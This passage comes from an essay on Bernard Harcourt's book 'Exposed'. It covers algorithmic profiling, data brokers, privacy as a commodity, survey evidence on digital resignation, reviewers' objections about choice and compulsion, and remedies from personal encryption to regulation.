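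Matching people to their doubles would not settle arguments about fairness either. Third Bit cites a 2017 proof by the researcher Alexandra Chouldechova about calibration, which means that a given score goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot also give them equal error rates. This holds whether the score comes from matching a person to a double or from a table.

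Intelligence agencies often profile people by whom they contact rather than whom they resemble. Laursen, reviewing Harcourt, explains that metadata, such as the origin and destination of a message, lets analysts place someone in a network and estimate the probability that its members include a terrorist or a drug dealer. Doppelgänger logic describes Netflix much better than this kind of NSA work, since a person can phone a suspect without behaving like one.

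### The digital double

Harcourt also uses "double" in another sense. In the Télérama interview *Joie d'offrir, plaisir d'être fiché* (2020), he recalls the historian Ernst Kantorowicz's account of the king's two bodies, one natural and mortal, the other mystical and immortal. He says every subject today has a digital self that grows with each click and an old "analogue" self that fades like a Polaroid. This digital double is a profile of the person herself, whereas a doppelgänger in the matching sense is someone else. In the film example, Ana's digital double is her row of ratings, and her doppelgänger is Ben.

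Harcourt says in the same interview that the algorithm knows better than we do which film we will want next. Ditum argues nearly the opposite in *How Netflix's algorithm can find exactly what I like*, saying that for some of the services that seem to know most about us, there is no "you". The arithmetic above supports Ditum's view, because it used three numbers about Ana and would have worked equally well if she had been a household of four sharing one account.

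Other profiles are much richer. Harcourt's 2014 paper draws on the journalist Yasha Levine, who studied two patents that Google filed before it launched Gmail. Levine concluded that Google could combine the subjects discussed in a user's emails and attachments with her searches, purchases, income and marital status, and could infer her personality type and values. The patents are better evidence of what Google planned than of what it did, but they show that much of a profile can be guesswork.

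Many of those guesses are based on resemblance. Kohl and Eisler report that a few Facebook likes are enough to reveal correlations with sexual orientation, religion, drug use and whether someone's parents separated. Software can learn such links from people whose traits are known, then apply them to people who haven't disclosed theirs. This is awkward for a theory of voluntary exposure, because other people's disclosures can expose a reticent person who resembles them.

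The guesses are often wrong. Privacy International (2018) gives the example of a model that infers a 75% chance that someone fits a category. Even if that figure is accurate, 250 of every 1,000 people with the same score don't fit, and a buyer who sees only the label can't tell which ones.

### What a profile costs

Harcourt's figures for the data trade date from 2012 to 2014. More than 4,000 companies acted as data brokers, and he puts the industry's 2012 revenue at $156 billion. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, who held hearings on the trade in December 2013, said this was twice the US intelligence budget. Acxiom, which held about 1,500 data points per person, processed more than 50 trillion data "transactions" a year.

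A record of someone's age, gender and location sold for $0.0005, and details of their income and shopping sold for $0.001. A record showing that a woman was in her second trimester of pregnancy sold for $0.11, because new parents change what they buy. The name and address of a person with cancer, diabetes or depression sold for $0.26.

These prices are hard to reconcile with the total. Even at 26 cents each, $156 billion would buy 600 billion records, over 80 for every person then alive. The total probably covers a much wider business than the sale of lists, so it shouldn't be taken as the value of people's stolen secrets.

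Many of the lists also follow the older, actuarial logic. InfoUSA, another broker, advertised 3.3 million "Elderly Opportunity Seekers" and a list of 500,000 gamblers over 55, at 8.5 cents apiece. One list came with the comment "These people are gullible." A buyer of such a list learns that someone belongs to a group, which is enough for a swindler. Medbase200, the broker behind the list of rape victims, withdrew it after the hearings, along with lists of domestic violence victims and people with HIV. It kept selling others, including one of 227 million people with "ailments, diseases and conditions", a category too broad to reveal much about anyone in it.

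The commercial use of matching is clearer when an advertiser gives a platform a list of its existing customers and asks for more people like them. Facebook introduced such a service, Lookalike Audiences, in 2013.

### Privacy as a commodity

Harcourt connects this trade with a change in values. He argues that people once thought of privacy as an essential human attribute and now treat it as "something that can be bought or sold in a market" (176). They discuss its cost but seldom its benefits (175). Chemillier contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who considered privacy a human need. Pele adds that Harcourt sees dignity and autonomy undergoing the same change, as courts and policymakers come to treat people as rational choosers with no moral or spiritual core.

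Anda Zahiu, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest who reviewed the book in 2017, finds this partly unconvincing. She argues that people who really saw their privacy as property would guard it more closely and would have the strongest possible case for owning their data. News that companies had sold and misused it should then have caused an uproar, but there was little reaction. She concludes that neoliberal ideas, properly understood, don't produce passive citizens.

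Zahiu's objection counts against the claim that ordinary people have come to think like owners. Harcourt had said the reverse in his 2014 paper, where he found it ironic that people in a world of private property never feel entitled to own their personal information. The two statements are compatible if privacy has become a commodity for the companies that trade in it, but not for the people it comes from. This claim is more modest than the book's, and the objection does not refute it.

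She also assumes that people guard whatever they own, but they readily give up things that sell for little and are a nuisance to protect. If each of the 4,000 brokers had paid a woman the going rate for her income and shopping history, she would have received $4 in total, and she might sensibly have decided that this wasn't worth an afternoon of changing her settings. Withholding the data might not have protected her much either, since a company that knows enough about Ben can make a fair guess about Ana.

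## How reviewers judged the book: choice, compulsion and resistance

Most reviewers admired *Exposed*. Paul Bernal, a lecturer in internet and privacy law, called it "fascinating, erudite and deeply disturbing" in Times Higher Education. Pele singled out the chapter on doppelgänger logic, and Chemillier liked that Harcourt keeps his distance from the idea of a surveillance society. The reviewer for The New Republic found him persuasive on the dangers of an alliance between government and business, but noted that the section on resistance is the slimmest in the book.

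Hardly any reviewers disputed that pleasure draws people online, but they disagreed about how much choice people have, and so about who should fix the problem. Bernal read Harcourt as placing much of the responsibility, and the solution, "squarely on us". He didn't object to this, but two other reviewers did.

### Impelled or compelled

Astra Taylor wrote in The Intercept that Harcourt's analysis depends on desire, but that "we are as much compelled as we are impelled" to take part. Students hear that they should manage their social media profiles to get into a good college, adults keep up LinkedIn pages to find work, and journalists learn that they must join Twitter to promote their writing. Her clearest example is the credit score, which people look after to avoid higher interest rates and fees, not for pleasure. Taylor expected start-ups to build new scores from data brokers' records.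 People who had started a friends list for pleasure might then avoid "friending" anyone an algorithm rated a credit risk, for fear of hurting their own scores.

Taylor also doubts that the pleasure is as free as it feels. Broadcasters used to shape opinion from above, which critics called "manufacturing consent". She calls the newer arrangement "manufacturing compulsion", because users click and feel in charge while recommendations, advertising and addictive design weaken their autonomy. This is close to Harcourt's view of desire. Pressure from employers fits his view less easily, since a job applicant would keep up her LinkedIn page even if she hated doing it.

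AlterNet's reviewer accused Harcourt of getting into "dangerous victim-blaming territory". The reviewer imagined an intern competing with nine others for one job. At lunch the boss jokes about her ten-year-old phone, and she realizes she has lost her chance. She then buys a new phone, which she may well enjoy, so the purchase mixes desire with necessity. The reviewer concluded that dismantling the system would take "a political movement, not a temperance movement".

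Pele, a far friendlier reader, adds evidence for the same objection. He notes that online confessions also serve self-promotion (100), and cites Adam Arvidsson's work on freelancers who have to maintain a reputation on social networks to get their next job. Pele wonders how people find the time and energy to expose themselves when the economy already demands so much of both, and one answer is that many of them do it as part of their work.

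Harcourt had conceded some of this. *Harcourt, Bernard. La société d'exposition. Seuil, 2020* (2022), a Spanish-language review of the French edition, cites passages in which he calls being connected a necessity, not a choice (27 in that edition). In them he also says that teenagers and young adults can hardly make friends or arrange a date without social networks (26), and that people who try to resist have few other ways to publicise an event (105). These pressures are mostly social and Taylor's are mostly economic, but in both cases people lose something by staying away. Harcourt doesn't say how much of people's exposure comes from such pressure. In his 2020 interview with Télérama, he said that nobody forces us into a place where others will watch us and that we go there enthusiastically, but also that we don't know how to carry out a basic task without exposing ourselves. Both can be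 true of the same person, who might pay a bill through her bank's app and then post her holiday photographs.

Harcourt has a better defence against the charge of blaming victims than his critics allow. He argues that people adjust to their surroundings and form new identities under the influence of the power around them (224). If a company has spent years making its app hard to put down, a user's wish to open it is partly the company's work. She can admit the wish without accepting the blame, much as a smoker has to recognise her craving in order to quit but can still hold the tobacco company responsible. The AlterNet reviewer partly agrees, accepting that Harcourt describes the craving so that people can counter it. Chemillier likewise takes from the book that resistance begins when people admit their own role.

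Still, Harcourt's language gives grounds for the charge. He writes that people expose themselves "knowingly" and in "a mad frenzy of disclosure", and he ends by calling on each of them to resist. His defence also covers only the desires that the system shapes. The intern's boss makes it hard for her to refuse but doesn't shape what she wants, so the defence doesn't cover her case.

### Why people say they give up their data

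*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015), published a few months before *Exposed*, tested a related claim, long made by marketers, that people hand over data as a fair trade for discounts and services. The study used telephone interviews with 1,506 adult internet users in the United States in February and March 2015. Of these, 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information "without my knowing", and 71% disagreed that free Wi-Fi entitles a store to monitor what they do online while they are there. Fewer, 55%, disagreed that a store may use the information it has about them to build a picture of them that improves its service. Only 4% accepted all three exchanges, though 21% counted as supporters of the tradeoff on a looser measure that averaged the three answers.

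Yet 43% said they would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts. Turow and colleagues attribute the gap to resignation. They counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had "come to accept" having little. Of the sample, 84% agreed with the first statement, 65% with the second and 58% with both.

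Turow and colleagues stress that 57% of those who took the supermarket deal were resigned, while only 32% supported tradeoffs. But 58% of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more likely than anyone else to accept. The published percentages imply the following rates:

| Group | Share taking the supermarket deal |
|---|---|
| Resigned | about 42% |
| Not resigned | about 44% |
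| Tradeoff supporters | about 66% |
| Everyone else | about 37% |

Believing in the bargain therefore predicts who accepts it. Turow and colleagues acknowledge that they found no statistical relationship between resignation and accepting the bargain, and they base their argument on how common resignation is. The survey is strong evidence against the marketers' claim that most people consider the bargain fair, but much weaker evidence that resignation causes people to give up their data.

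Acceptance also fell as interviewers spelled out what the supermarket would infer about shoppers, to 33% for whether they buy low-fat food and 19% for their racial or ethnic background. This fits Harcourt's claim that the system depends on opacity. But people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which counts against the hope that exposing surveillance will be enough to make people resist it.

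But the supermarket question can't test Harcourt's central claim, because people don't join loyalty schemes to be seen. Someone who loves posting photographs could agree with both resignation statements, which concern marketers rather than her friends.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, developed the survey's idea into a theory. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies and other digital entities know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the helplessness. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) lists the practices they identify, including privacy policies too complex to follow, settings that offer only superficial control, and "seductive surveillance", which plays up convenience. Seduction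 is also one of Harcourt's six features, so the two theories have more in common than the dispute over choice suggests.

The two accounts may also describe different moments in the same person's life. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) followed the same mobile users over time and describes how they can accept useful functions at first, then become vigilant, and then resigned once the technology seems beyond their control. If that sequence is common, Harcourt better explains why people start using the technology, while Draper and Turow better explain why they keep using it.

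The newest surveys mostly support the view that people are compelled to share their data. In March 2026 Australia's privacy regulator asked 1,504 adults how often a request for consent felt like a real choice, "or just something you have to click to keep going" (OAIC 2026). Of the respondents, 68% answered "rarely" or "never" and 8% "always" or "often". Just over half (52%) agreed that they accept sharing personal information because they would otherwise miss out on "essential services or opportunities", while 22% disagreed. Agreement was higher among people aged 25 to 49 (58%) than among those over 50 (46%), as one would expect if work and family life create much of the pressure. But the first question is almost a leading one, and the second offers no other reason for sharing, such as enjoyment.

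Open questions avoid that problem. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* reports a survey of 2,074 UK adults that the British consumer organisation Which? ran in May 2026. It found that 71% worried about how businesses collect and use their data, up from 60% in August 2023. Asked to explain in their own words, the worried respondents mostly mentioned not knowing what businesses do with their data and having it sold to third parties. Those who weren't worried mainly trusted institutions or their own precautions. Apathy was the next most common reason, and some were resigned. One woman wrote that she had bigger worries because she could barely afford her groceries. These answers don't fit either theory neatly, since many of the unworried felt neither helpless nor seduced.

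European figures suggest that resignation is not a complete explanation. Eurostat data reported in The Brussels Times' *Vast majority of EU internet users protected their data in 2025* show that 76.9% of EU internet users took some step that year to manage access to their personal data, up from 73.2% in 2023. Almost 59% refused to let companies use it for advertising. Euronews (2026) reports that 46% limited access to their social media profiles or shared online storage, a rise of five points. People who thought control was hopeless would be unlikely to take these steps. Because these users also stayed online, it seems that many want the pleasure or the service without the tracking and will refuse the tracking when they can.

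### Disobedience and the state

Harcourt attributes the lack of resistance partly to democracy itself. He borrows the idea of democratic despotism from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French observer of the United States. Tocqueville feared a mild government that would provide for its citizens' security, needs and pleasures until they grew too passive to govern themselves. According to Pele, Harcourt adds that Americans treat surveillance, policing and punishment as unpleasant necessities outside political debate. Tocqueville did something similar when he defended surveillance in prisons and left prisons out of *Democracy in America*, as Chemillier notes.

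Apathy can't be the whole explanation, because many Americans favoured surveillance. Harcourt himself reports, according to AlterNet, that 56% of Americans considered the NSA's tracking of phone calls a good way to fight terrorism.

Harcourt's remedies begin with steps one person can take, such as encrypting email, using the Tor browser to hide which sites they visit, or leaving Facebook for Diaspora, a smaller alternative. He quotes the security journalist Patrick Gray's admission that such tools won't save anyone the NSA is already targeting. They are meant to stop wholesale collection. Complete protection, according to The New Republic, would require avoiding phone calls and carrying only cash. Few people could live like that, and Taylor takes Harcourt's remark that privacy "has been privatized" as a sign that privacy is becoming a luxury.

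Whistleblowers go further, and Harcourt discusses Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Snowden, along with Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, who wanted to turn the panopticon round so that citizens could watch the state (269). Pele points out that governments have punished such people heavily. Harcourt sees another weakness in leaks, writing that it is one thing to know about surveillance and "quite another to remember long enough to care".

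The book ends with political disobedience, a form of resistance that rejects the way people are governed and follows no leader, party or programme. Harcourt had already written about it in *Occupy* (2013), a book with W. J. T. Mitchell and Michael Taussig on the protests against inequality that began near Wall Street in 2011. He wants movements without leaders partly because a successful movement can rebuild the oppressive structures it set out to remove (281). Taylor took part in the Occupy protests and suggests that some who were there would dispute that the movement was leaderless. She thinks the better lesson of Occupy was its willingness to challenge capitalism and inequality directly.

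Taylor also has a practical objection to boycotting Facebook, which Harcourt considers radical. More than a billion people were on Facebook when she wrote, and a movement confined to people who know how to use obscure, secure alternatives will stay small. She argues that movements also gain more energy from people's grievances than from "chastising them for complacency". She wants a mass movement to make the state enforce antitrust law against the largest firms, pass a general privacy law and protect the workers of companies such as Uber. The state could also fund public alternatives such as municipal broadband. The AlterNet reviewer also imagines publicly funded email and social networks that don't sell data, a possibility Harcourt acknowledges without much faith.

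He has some reason for doubt. The main American reform after Snowden, the USA Freedom Act of June 2015, ended the NSA's own bulk storage of phone records. Telecoms companies kept the records instead and supplied them on request, so the data still passed between members of Harcourt's "tentacular oligarchy". The law did not change the mass collection of online communications.

But this shows the weakness of one law aimed at one agency. Taylor proposes to regulate the companies, and Europeans' refusals of advertising show that people will use a right to say no when they have one. Regulation could also help the intern, who can't protect herself by deleting an app, by limiting what employers and lenders may do with her data. Such laws have public support. OAIC's *ACAPS 2026 Infographics* (2026) reports that 93% of Australians favour a legal right to have organisations delete their personal information,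 although agreeing in a survey takes much less commitment than joining a movement.

It is less clear what sort of grievance would get them to join. Gagrčin, Toth and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived personal and societal data harms shape users' data control preferences*, found that young Europeans who saw harm to themselves tended to give up on individual control, while those who saw harm to democracy were more likely to support both personal protections and regulation. A campaign built on personal injuries could therefore deepen resignation. That is a problem for Harcourt, who puts so much weight on damage to the self, and for Taylor if she has private grievances in mind. Both could reasonably conclude that a movement should talk about democracy first.

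### The French edition and Harcourt's later views

Éditions du Seuil published Sophie Renaut's French translation, *La Société d'exposition*, in January 2020. Harcourt had cut a technical chapter full of data already available in French. The Belgian newspaper L'Echo (2020) praised his patient philosophical analysis for showing the size of the trap closing on us.

Thibault Le Texier was far harsher. His draft review of about 9,000 words, *Penser la surveillance au-delà de Foucault* ("Thinking about surveillance beyond Foucault"), called the book superficial, surreal and out of date. The source for these verdicts is Harcourt's reply, which quotes two drafts but gives little of Le Texier's reasoning. Le Texier also suggested to Harcourt's publisher that Harcourt had abandoned the thesis of *Exposed* in *The Counterrevolution* (2018), which argues that the American government has turned counterinsurgency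 methods on its own citizens.

Harcourt answered that the expository society was the foundation of *The Counterrevolution*. People's willing exposure makes possible the "total information awareness" that a government needs if it treats its population as a potential insurgency. The two books are compatible in this respect, because *Exposed* explains where the data comes from and *The Counterrevolution* explains what a government does with it. They are less compatible on who is in charge. The later book's subtitle, *How Our Government Went to War Against Its Own Citizens*, puts the state back at the centre, where Harcourt had declined to put it in *Exposed*. He didn't repudiate his thesis about desire, but he shifted the emphasis of his account of power.

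On the charge that the book had dated, Harcourt told Télérama that everything in it had intensified and that what was embryonic in 2015 had fully arrived. He had moved closer to Taylor's view of the remedy. He said people won't change the situation by limiting their own use of digital technology, and he mentioned two collective or legal alternatives: giving people property rights in their data, or turning the data into a commons run by a non-profit association. He thought neither would get far until someone found a better way of stimulating our pleasure centres.

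Harcourt has since written two books, *Cooperation* (2023) and *Le Coopérisme* (2026), about cooperatives, businesses that their workers or customers own and run together. A data commons could work on the same principle, but Harcourt says people would have to enjoy it as much as they enjoy Instagram.
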